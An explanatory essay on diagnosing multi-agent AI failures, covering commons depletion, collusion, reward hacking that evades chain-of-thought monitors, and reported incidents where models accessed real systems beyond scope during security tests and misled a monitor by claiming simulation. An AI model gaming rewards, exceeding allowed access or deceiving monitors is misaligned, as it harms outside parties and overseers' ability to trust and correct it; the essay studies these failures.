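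*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes "factored" systems, in which no change that raises an agent's own utility can lower the utility of the whole, so a tragedy of the commons can't occur. The lake isn't factored, because a boat that takes 5 extra tonnes gains 3 while the group loses 5. It would be factored if each boat were rewarded for the total catch.

This diagnosis seems right when one party owns the whole system. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) simulates a water plant with four valves, each supplying a different part of society, such as industry or agriculture. A learning agent controls each valve. Its reward is the water it delivers, plus its neighbours' rewards multiplied by a weight α that the designer chooses. If α is 0, each agent is rewarded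 only for its own supply. If the agents then drain the plant, the operator can't blame their conflicting interests, because its own engineers created that conflict when they set the rewards.

Even for a single owner, though, giving every agent the group's goal isn't always the best choice. "Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox" points out that every router in a large communication network would need data on the entire network's throughput at each step. An agent may also have trouble telling which of its actions affected a shared reward. In another of Guo and colleagues' games, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river. Individual rewards produced a return of 0 and a common reward produced 970, but agents that valued each other's rewards at half their own reached 1,780. Some self-interest in the reward can therefore help the group.

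The misspecification view fails when the agents belong to different people. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which several people, the principals, each delegate to their own agent. They separate problems of control, where an agent doesn't act as its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where agents that do act as their principals want still fail to work well together. They prove that cooperation can fail almost totally even when control is perfect. In some games with only two agents and two choices each, every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always makes its best response, yet the only equilibrium is nearly as bad as the worst conceivable result.

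The five boats fit this description if each has a different owner. An owner who rewrote their boat's reward to favour restraint would lose 3 tonnes in every row of the table. All the owners would gain if they changed all five rewards together, but none of them has made a mistake that they could correct alone.

Depletion isn't necessarily a misspecification even when one designer controls every agent. Perolat and colleagues controlled all twelve of their agents, but selfish rewards suited their purpose, which was to model how self-interested users of a resource behave. A commercial supplier would be harder to judge. Suppose one company sold the same fishing agent to all five owners. It could program every agent to hold back, and each customer would then catch 20 tonnes instead of 15. But each customer would prefer to be the exception and catch 23, so the company would have to refuse what every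 customer wanted. Whether its selfish agents are misspecified depends on whether the company is responsible for the lake or only for serving each customer.

Rewards also aren't the only thing that determines whether a shared stock survives. Danassis and colleagues simulated fisheries with up to 64 agents, each of which knew only its own past actions and rewards. When they let all the agents see the same repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, unrelated to the fish, the agents' combined earnings rose by 258 percent on average. The agents could use the numbers to coordinate when they fished, for example by taking turns or leaving the fish alone for a time. The way agents were rewarded hadn't changed, so selfish rewards can't be the whole explanation for the poor results without the signal.

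### Overfishing as overoptimization

Manheim classifies overfishing differently, as "accidental steering", in which agents together push a system further than any of them anticipated, much as a single agent can do harm by optimizing a proxy too hard. The paper calls such multi-agent failures closely related to specification gaming. If that is right, an emptied lake is closer to gaming than the five-boat example suggests.

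In Manheim's model, each agent i controls one quantity, xᵢ, and all the agents have the same goal, G:

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T

G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

Here a is a constant and T is a threshold beyond which the system breaks down. Manheim's example is overfishing across several regions, where each group sees its local fish but not the total. Suppose T is 50 and there are five groups of fishers. If each group takes 10 tonnes, the goal's value is a + 50, but if each takes 11, it drops to a − 55. The agents are collaborating, and they cross the threshold only because none of them can see what the others are taking.

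Agents that share a goal can deplete a fishery because they don't know the total catch, and they would stop at 50 tonnes if they knew it. The five boats have a different problem, because they could see the whole table and still be tempted to take 15. Manheim acknowledges that real fishing groups are usually selfish rather than collaborative, and writes that this makes the dynamics "even more extreme". Selfishness also changes what would prevent the collapse, since information that is enough for collaborators may not be enough for competitors.

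Guo and colleagues' results suggest that ignorance wasn't the main problem in the apple game. Their agents saw only a small square of the map under both kinds of reward, yet they harvested far more with the common reward. The unread messages in *Worse Together* and the gains that Danassis and colleagues achieved with a shared signal are closer to Manheim's account. Piatti and colleagues' fishery, where most language models failed to foresee their effect on the group, may be another such case.

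The boats could also fit under a separate heading in Manheim's categories, "coordination failure", which covers agents that clash although their goals could be compatible, including agents that waste funds competing for a resource. Manheim cites research on the overuse of public goods under that heading, and also describes the collapse in the overfishing example as a "coordination failure". The disagreement is therefore partly about how to classify one example.

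A larger disagreement concerns the cause. Manheim traces all of these failures to agents whose models don't fully account for other agents' behavior. A better model wouldn't help with a single decision like the one in the table. A boat's crew that predicted perfectly that the other four would take 15 tonnes would still do best by taking 15 itself. Over many months, a better model might help a great deal, because a crew has a reason to hold back only if it can foresee that the others will retaliate.

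## Group failures that resemble commons depletion

A crew that can't foresee next month's stock may empty a lake even if nobody else fishes there. The single-agent control would reveal this, because a lone agent would make the same mistake. But the control can't distinguish overfishing by rivals from group failures that don't come from competition for a shared stock, such as two agents exploiting a score together or each member of a team leaving a safety check to somebody else.

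### Overfishing by mistake

In GovSim, the simulation that includes Piatti and colleagues' fishery, five copies of one language model share a resource for up to 12 months. Each month they privately choose how much to harvest, see what everyone took and then discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses for good. The resource can be a lake, a pasture grazed by sheep or a river polluted by factories, and all three follow the same growth rule. The prompts explain the rules in wording meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

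The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, mostly did badly. Of the 13 in the main results, eight never kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 percent. Groups of Llama-3-8B agents used up the resource in the first month every time, so each agent got 20 units on average instead of the 120 it would have got with restraint.

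That is a poor result even for a selfish agent, but it isn't enough to identify the cause, since an agent doesn't benefit from holding back when the others are about to take everything.

Piatti and colleagues' explanation is that most models lacked foresight. To support it, they tested each model on four skills, with 150 problems per skill. In one test, the model chose a harvest without group discussion, and no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. The test comes close to a single-agent control, but the model answered separate problems instead of managing a resource for a year. Survival time also rose with scores on the other three tests, so the correlations can't show which skill mattered most.

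The researchers then tried a remedy based on the question "What if everybody does that?" from moral philosophy. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. The sentence changed nobody's reward, so any temptation to overfish remained, and the longer survival supports the explanation based on skill. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe amount, so they may have benefited either from thinking about everyone acting alike or just from learning that number.

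Incentives mattered too. In another experiment, four copies of GPT-4o managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. The newcomer was the same model, so it was presumably no worse at arithmetic, but it also hadn't seen what the others did before it arrived.

When the researchers prevented the agents of the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22 percent. Discussion could have helped by restraining greedy agents through negotiation or by giving confused agents the information they lacked. The researchers used GPT-4-turbo to classify the messages from ordinary runs, and it labeled 54 percent as negotiation and 45 percent as information sharing.

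### Incentives or competence?

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed communication from GovSim and compared two ways of prompting the agents to reason. With the first, each agent predicted what the others would do and chose its best response. With the second, each agent worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the work, then took the part that matched its public role. The total gain was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second.

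Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' similarity. In their simpler game, two agents collect coloured balls, and if both reach for the same ball, neither gets it. Copies of one model tend to choose the same ball, collide, correct themselves in the same way and collide again. Neither agent gains from a collision, so this is purely a coordination problem. The GovSim result also suggests a lack of competence, because both groups received the same information. However, the second prompt included an instruction to divide a contested resource into shares, which is close to an instruction to hold back.

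Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws for their fishery as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and one that fell short and had no savings left dropped out permanently. A run succeeded if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and nobody dropped out through poverty, even if the group had expelled a member. When the lake could supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 that five agents needed, lawmaking raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 52.5 to 75 percent. (The gain is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made.)

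Either explanation could account for this gain. A binding limit on catches assures each agent that the others will hold back too, which removes one reason to overfish. It also means only one agent has to work out a safe catch, and the rest can obey the limit without understanding it.

The advantage disappeared when the lake shrank and could supply only 28 units a round, with a success rate of 2.5 percent with laws and zero without. Since 28 units feed exactly four agents, restraint alone couldn't have kept all five going, so this version isn't a true commons problem. The group needed either outside supplies or fewer members.

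Self-interest influenced the votes. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to approve a law they had written when the preview showed it would expel them than when it would expel someone else. For Qwen 3.5 122B, approval fell from 85 to 3 percent. Competence also played a part. Letting the agents reason at greater length raised the success rate under scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, even though the lake and the agents' needs were the same. All 11 successful runs with longer reasoning involved expelling a member.

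A treasury of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, also raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, or 11 of 40 runs. In ten of those 11, nobody had to leave. If the agents had kept the lake full, the treasury could have covered a shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. Scarcity therefore doesn't easily explain why the other 29 runs failed.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, kept the model fixed and changed how much power each agent had. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. An agent earns a point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar that remains. Taking another $3 therefore gives it a net gain of 0.25 points, while each of the other three loses 0.75. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going for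 12 rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a "king" who chose last and could take everything that was left. Of those five models, only GPT-4o still succeeded every time, and three failed every time.

The same models had managed the pool before, and the king's incentives don't explain the change, because a king who looked ahead would hold back. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 20 points and can do so in all 12 rounds, for a total of 240. A king who takes the whole $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. GPT-4o-mini's kings did roughly that in the first round. The four agents then earned an average of 42 points combined, whereas each agent had averaged 258 when power was equal.

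In this example, emptying the pool is worthwhile only in the last round. Borah shows runs in which kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until then and a large share at the end, so they seem to have understood their position. The other collapses suggest that a model may manage a resource well as an equal but still lack foresight when it has power over the others.

The way a prompt describes the relations between agents can change how well they manage a shared resource. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim with the same models and rules but varied whether the prompt described these relations as friendly or hostile. With three agents, entirely positive relations clearly led to better management than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relations,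 positive descriptions sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. These descriptions may work like a change of incentives, since an agent told to regard the others favourably may care somewhat about their catches.

Improved skill can also resolve a real conflict of incentives. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments by Foerster and colleagues (2018) on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Ordinary learning agents kept betraying each other. Agents that considered how their actions would affect the other's learning discovered tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and betraying only in response to betrayal. Both kinds of agent faced the same payoffs, so a group rescued by better reasoning may still have faced a real dilemma.

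An investigator could start with the single-agent control to find out why a group emptied its lake. If a lone copy of the model conserves the fish, the investigator could then ask the agents in the group for forecasts before each harvest. If the agents correctly foresee the collapse, and overfish because they expect the others to do so anyway, the group has a commons problem.

### Exploiting a score together

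Agents can also produce a bad result together while doing well by their own rewards. Dharna and colleagues give an example from PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The method aims to prepare an agent, called the protagonist, for varied conditions by constantly giving it new levels of suitable difficulty. A second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same levels, and a third agent designs them. The designing agent's reward is

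antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist also benefits from a larger gap, and the protagonist from a smaller one. If the antagonist does well on a level and the protagonist does badly, the level must be solvable, but the protagonist has not yet mastered it. The gap should therefore show how much the protagonist still has to learn.

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot, letting the designing agent change a joint's resistance during each attempt. Training failed. The designing agent appeared to tell the two players apart, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

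Suppose the antagonist would score 8 and the protagonist 6 under equal conditions. By helping the antagonist and hindering the protagonist, the designing agent might change the scores to 9 and 1. Its reward, the gap between the scores, would rise from 2 to 8, though the protagonist would have no more to learn than before.

The researchers never fully established how the designing agent recognized the players. The players may have begun to visit different states, such as different positions of the robot. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the designing agent could identify, which would make the collusion mutual.

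This case meets most of the proposed criteria for gaming, since the gap was a sensible measure while both players faced the same conditions, and the researchers could repair the measure without changing their aim. A single-agent control wouldn't help to diagnose it, because PAIRED has no version with one agent. The agents' own rewards are more informative, because the agents that widened the gap in PAIRED gained from doing so, unlike those that stripped the apple field. Applying identical forces to both players would be a further check, since it should remove the gain from favouritism.

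Collusion can also occur between networks whose interests coincide completely. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Training favoured final images that matched the originals, regardless of how the information got through. A map has no room for all the detail in a photograph, so the system hid the detail in faint noise that people couldn't see, as Chu and colleagues (2017) discovered. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final image, although that part of the map had looked plain grey.

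Gaming can look like good management of a commons. In the StarCraft case, a separate agent controlled each unit, and the agents together maintained a renewable supply by letting enemy shields regenerate, which the five boats fail to do. But the agents were supposed to defeat the enemy, and they kept it alive instead.

The hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator while competing. The hiders learned to block entrances with boxes, and the seekers responded by using ramps to get over the walls. This contest eventually led to the surfing and vanishing-ramp exploits. Since one team succeeded when the other failed, there was no outcome both would have preferred, and so no commons problem. Fixing the physics would end the exploits even if the rewards stayed the same. In the five-boat example, the boats have a reason to overfish even though the lake works as its designers intended.

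### A check that nobody makes

A group may also neglect something that any member would have done alone. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the groups achieved business goals better but were less aligned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause.

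In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treating just the 27 needed to reach 95 percent and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how to balance the two goals.

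Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for the two less capable models.

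This is the reverse of GovSim, where the stronger models generally did better, so a simple lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But the gap doesn't always grow with capability. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, and were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each coder had a part to finish, but none was responsible for checking that the parts worked safely together.

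The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after adjusting statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (points) | Gain left after adjustment (points) |
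|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The safety document listed the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. Only using both reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents. The lead alone worked well with three models but unevenly with the other two. The document did not lead to more testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious about their own parts.

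Several plausible remedies did not reliably help. The group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models, but its average gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program, or to report concerns to the manager. It apparently mattered that one particular agent had both the job and the authority to do it.

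The adjusted figures suggest that neglected checks explain most of the gap in the sepsis task, but they don't prove it, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random while the agents determined whether testing and fixing took place. In the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. The lead and document together were again the most reliable arrangement, so they may help for other reasons too. All the models came from Anthropic.

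The agents shared a goal, and nothing in the set-up gave a coder a private benefit from leaving the program unchecked. Staying within an assigned part can also be a sensible way to follow instructions. The lack of checking could still be called a collective-action failure if checking takes effort and each coder would prefer that someone else do it. However, users of a depleted commons do worse by every measure, and these teams did not, since programs that missed more patients also tended to cost less.

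The safety lead's success doesn't settle whether the team has a collective-action problem, because a warden with enough authority could also protect a lake from competing boats. A clearer test would be to vary how much of a coder's own budget checking uses. If coders check when it uses none of their budget but stop when it uses up their budget, they have a collective-action problem. If they leave the program unchecked even when checking uses none of their budget, although any of them would have checked it when working alone, the more likely cause is the way the team divides responsibility.

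## How a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair

A warden with enough authority can stop rival boats from overfishing a lake, but not if the boats can falsify the sonar readings the warden relies on. An empty lake looks the same whether the warden lacked authority or relied on false readings. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on testing language models and their safety, makes a similar point about Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories of proxy failure. It calls the categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it.

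### Five tests, cheapest first

An investigator can look for the mechanism with five tests, starting with those that need only records and conversations, because the others require new runs.

1. Check whether the specified score rose.
2. Show the designers the behaviour.
3. Close the suspected loophole and run the system again.
4. Run the single-agent control.
5. Test the relevant skill separately.

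If the harmful behaviour scores badly on the specified objective, the system was neither gaming that objective nor pursuing it successfully. It may have learned the wrong goal, lacked skill or lost out to competitors. A high score rules out much less, because it fits gaming, faithful pursuit and plain success. The result can also depend on how long one measures, since when all five boats overfish, each boat's catch rises in the first month but falls over two months. If a finished model cheats on a task a user stated in words, there may be no score to check.

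If the designers are happy with the behaviour, it isn't gaming, though it may still harm other people. If they object, the investigator can ask whether they would change the measure or the aim. Wanting to keep the aim suggests that the measure or environment is faulty, but not necessarily that there was a loophole, as in the case of the hospital algorithm. People revise their wishes once they see a result, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence than what they remember wanting.

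Suppose the owner replaces the sonar with one that no agent can fool and leaves the instruction unchanged. If the fish recover, the old sonar was probably the problem. If the lake empties again, there may have been no loophole, or the agent may have found another. The investigator therefore has to find out how the lake emptied the second time.

A single-agent control puts one boat, with the same reward, on a lake small enough for it to empty. If the boat conserves the fish, neither the reward nor a lack of skill is enough to explain the failure, so something about the group matters, though not necessarily competition. If the boat empties the lake, the failure doesn't need a group, although rivals might still make it worse.

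The investigator can test whether the agent understands how fish breed by asking it to forecast next month's stock after harvests of various sizes. Bad forecasts suggest an honest mistake. If the forecasts are good, that rules out ignorance, but an agent can still make a correct forecast when asked and fail to use it when fishing.

### Repairs on the lake

On the five-boat lake, a boat that takes 15 tonnes instead of 10 in the first month gains 3 tonnes over two months, whatever the others do. The table shows what different repairs would achieve if each boat maximizes its own reward. Fees are in tonnes of fish per tonne a boat takes above 10.

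| Repair | Boats that still take 15 tonnes | Total catch over two months (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 75 |
| More accurate sonar | 5 | 75 |
| Fee of 0.5 per extra tonne | 5 | 75 |
| One boat rewarded for the total catch | 4 | 80 |
| Every boat rewarded for the total catch | 0 | 100 |
| Fee of 0.7 per extra tonne | 0 | 100 |

Better sonar changes nothing because the boats already know how much fish there is and what their catches will do to it. It would help if the boats were overfishing because they overestimated the stock. Over many months it might also help competing boats by letting them notice cheating, but only if they could punish it.

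Rewarding every boat for the total catch removes the incentive to take extra, because a boat that takes 5 extra tonnes then lowers its own reward by 5.

The fee works by cancelling the private gain, which is 0.6 tonnes for each extra tonne, so any higher fee makes restraint the better choice. For n boats the fee has to exceed

1 − 2/n

This comes to 0.8 for ten boats and almost 1 for a very large fleet. If the warden shares the proceeds equally among the five boats, a boat that pays the fee gets a fifth of it back, so the fee has to exceed 0.75.

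Changing one boat's reward restrains only that boat. It catches 12 tonnes, while the other four catch 17 each. Compared with a lake where everyone overfishes, its owner loses 3 tonnes and the other four boats gain 8 in total. An investigator who tried this repair would see a slightly higher total catch and might conclude that the boat needed more correction, even though it is the other four that are still overfishing.

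The reverse error is to mistake gaming for overfishing by rivals. The lone agent herds a few fish under the sonar and catches the rest. Someone who finds the lake empty and suspects competition might recommend a quota, but the owner would check it with the same sonar, so the agent could keep the reading high and still catch as much as it liked. The owner needs better sonar in this case, although it would not have helped in the case of the five boats.

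Fees have the same weakness. If the warden's sonar detects only half of the extra tonnes, the fee has to exceed 1.2 to deter anyone, and if the crews can hide all of them, no fee is high enough. Quotas and fees can also create gaming where there was none, because crews that had no reason to fool the sonar now gain 3 tonnes by doing so. A false reading is itself dangerous, because crews that believe the lake is full will go on taking 50 tonnes a month from a stock that can't support it.

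### A correct repair that looked like a failure

Someone watching the StarCraft agents spare their enemies while the enemies' shields regenerated might have blamed poor teamwork and trained the agents to coordinate better. That would presumably have made the exploit more efficient. A single unit could probably have used the same exploit alone, which the single-agent control would have tested.

The designers correctly blamed the reward for damage and patched it, but according to Dharna and colleagues, the agents then began running out of bounds to let the game's own AI fight. Jakob Foerster remembers that the rewards were going up and the researchers thought training was going as planned, until they looked at what the agents were doing.

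These exploits had different causes, so the return of bad behaviour after a patch does not necessarily mean that the patch was wrong. Foerster places the escape in experiments without the extra rewards for intermediate steps, so whenever it happened, adjusting the shield rewards could not have prevented it. The researchers had to change what happened at the edge of the map. Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives should "remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

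### Rewarding the opposite of the goal

Calling something a hack can also hide the fact that there was no loophole to patch. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, wanted to know whether a second model, the monitor, can detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They needed hacking that they could label with certainty, so they wrote a true reward and a misspecified reward for each of three tasks:

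- In the length task, the prompt asks for an answer within a word limit. The misspecified reward pays only for answers that exceed it.
- In the judging task, the model divides a score between two answers that people liked equally, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. The true reward favours an even split, and the misspecified reward favours giving Gemini 0.9.
- In the coding task, the true reward pays for passing every test. The misspecified reward pays for passing at least one test and failing at least one.

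Yan and Hewitt count an answer as a hack if it earns more under the misspecified reward than under the true one. They trained three models on each reward. The models trained on the misspecified rewards hacked every time in the length task, at least 93 percent of the time in the judging task and 59 to 67 percent of the time in the coding task. Those trained on the true rewards never hacked in the length and judging tasks, but hacked 11 to 15 percent of the time in coding, where a solution that fails some tests may just be a poor solution and not a deliberate hack.

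These figures are weak evidence that models look for loopholes. In the length task, the misspecified reward is the true reward reversed, much like the flipped sign in Ziegler and colleagues' accident, so a model that writes too much is doing the only thing that earns reward. In the coding task, a correct solution earns nothing, whereas with ordinary incomplete tests it earns full reward and cheating is an alternative to it. The judging reward is closer to a biased proxy, since an even split still earns 0.6 out of 1, but the model again just moves towards what is plainly rewarded most.

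In the main version of the length task, the prompt asked for a short answer, so a model that wrote a long one can fairly be said to have cheated on its prompt. But Yan and Hewitt also ran a version that left the word limit out of the prompt. Two of the three models still exceeded the limit every time, and the third did so 66 percent of the time. Those answers still count as hacks under the label, even though the models disobeyed no instruction.

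The experiment shows that training on a reward can override a written instruction, and that a model's reasoning may give little sign of it. Models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On average across the tasks, the monitor flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. This is worrying whatever the behaviour is called. But a developer who treated the hack rates as a measure of loophole-seeking might spend months looking for exploits to close, when the problem was that the reward was backwards. To measure loophole-seeking, researchers need a reward that an honest solution can also earn, as in the text version of Boat Race, where completing laps would have earned about as much as the loop.

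Yan and Hewitt's proposed remedy could help with the diagnosis. After a training run, they show another model some answers with their rewards and ask it for eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward. For coding, one such description was that the reward was "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". They then train the model again, adding the description to half of the prompts when they generate answers. They remove it before training the model on those answers, so that the model learns to mention the real objective in its reasoning.

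The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18 to 85 percent, while the average hack rate fell only from 87 to 79 percent. So the method mostly makes hacks easier to detect and does little to prevent them. But a developer who reads that the reward is inverted can correct the reward directly, and may not need to retrain the model to report the inversion.

### Changing what a model learns from cheating

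Inoculation prompting also adds a description of unwanted behaviour to training prompts, but it leaves the description in place while the model learns. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for cases where improving the training signal is too expensive or impossible. For example, if the training examples include code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, the developers change the prompts to ask for such code. The trained model is then less likely to write it unasked than if the prompts had stayed the same.

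Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt works better for this purpose if it strongly elicits the behaviour before training, so developers can choose promising prompts in advance. The method is consistent with Azarbal and Gillioz's finding that a model learned to cheat less when the prompt that encouraged cheating stayed in its training data.

This repair is meant to change what the model learns from cheating, but it leaves the loophole open. An owner who couldn't replace a weak sonar might train the agent with the instruction "for this exercise, fool the sonar", hoping it wouldn't fool the sonar on a lake where nobody had asked it to. The method also wouldn't help with five boats whose owners want large catches and ask for them openly.

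It can also be hard to check whether inoculation has worked. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, and researchers have tried to prevent this with inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on such code under a standing instruction calling the model a "malicious, evil assistant" still misbehaved under some other instructions, including a benign one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the phrase used in training, or something close to it, can bring the misbehaviour back. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss this.

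### A misconfigured test or a reckless model

Anthropic had to revise its diagnosis in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The prompts told the models to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine but set no limits on where they could search. The prompts also said that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

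Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs it. Anthropic therefore directed most of its repairs at the test environment. It proposed to monitor tests more closely and hold their environments to a higher security standard, and suggested that stating clearly which systems were in scope might have prevented the problem.

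In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that covered a fourth incident and was more critical of the models. Its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, much as one would close a suspected loophole and rerun a system. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that it was not, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour.

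Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Although the same kind of misconfiguration exposed both models, better instructions might well have been enough for Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 seems to have needed different training.

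Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These views are compatible, since an incident can require both unintended access and a model prone to misusing it. But fixing the isolation isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

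Anthropic has hardened its test environments and added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also expanded training on tasks that are impossible to complete properly, where the model earns reward only by accepting failure. In simulated scenarios, Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released version of Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider range of such alignment tasks averaged about 2.8.

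The origin of the behaviour is less clear. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards probably weren't directly reinforcing them. But a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out a simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of its ordinary models did. Flawed rewards may contribute to this kind of recklessness even if they don't fully explain it. METR, which is investigating the incidents independently, has published a list of questions for such inquiries. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives.

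A model's own explanation of its behavior is weak evidence for a diagnosis. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### Who has to act

A diagnosis also determines who should make the repair. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind about highly capable future systems, group risks according to the repairs they need:

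- Misuse is harm that a user asks for, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it.
- Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

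To prevent misuse, the developer has to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. If the problem is misalignment, the developer has to improve oversight and training, and whoever runs the system has to monitor it in case those measures fail. Ordinary safety engineering deals with most mistakes. For example, operators can introduce a system in stages or use a "shield" that checks each action before the system carries it out. On the lake, a shield could block any harvest that would leave fewer than 50 tonnes.

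The five boats closely fit the definition of a structural risk, since correcting one boat raises the total catch only from 75 tonnes to 80. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which no single developer can create. The owners would have to agree on a rule, or someone with authority over the lake would have to impose one. If a single company ran all five boats, it could change their rewards. A team in which nobody checks the whole program can also fail even though no single agent is at fault, but the organization that runs the team can appoint a safety lead.

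The four areas don't separate gaming from faithful pursuit of a mistaken objective. Shah and colleagues count any flawed specification that gives a system the wrong incentives as a source of misalignment, so a fooled sonar and a flipped sign both fall under misalignment. Grouping them does little harm in deciding who has to act, because the developer has to correct both, but it would be a poor guide to what the developer should correct.

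The boundary between misalignment and mistakes is also hard to apply. A system "knows" the reason for its output, in their sense, if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. An agent that fails to forecast the collapse of the fish stock when asked might therefore still count as knowing about it, so a test of its forecasting skill can't settle whether a failure was a mistake in this sense.

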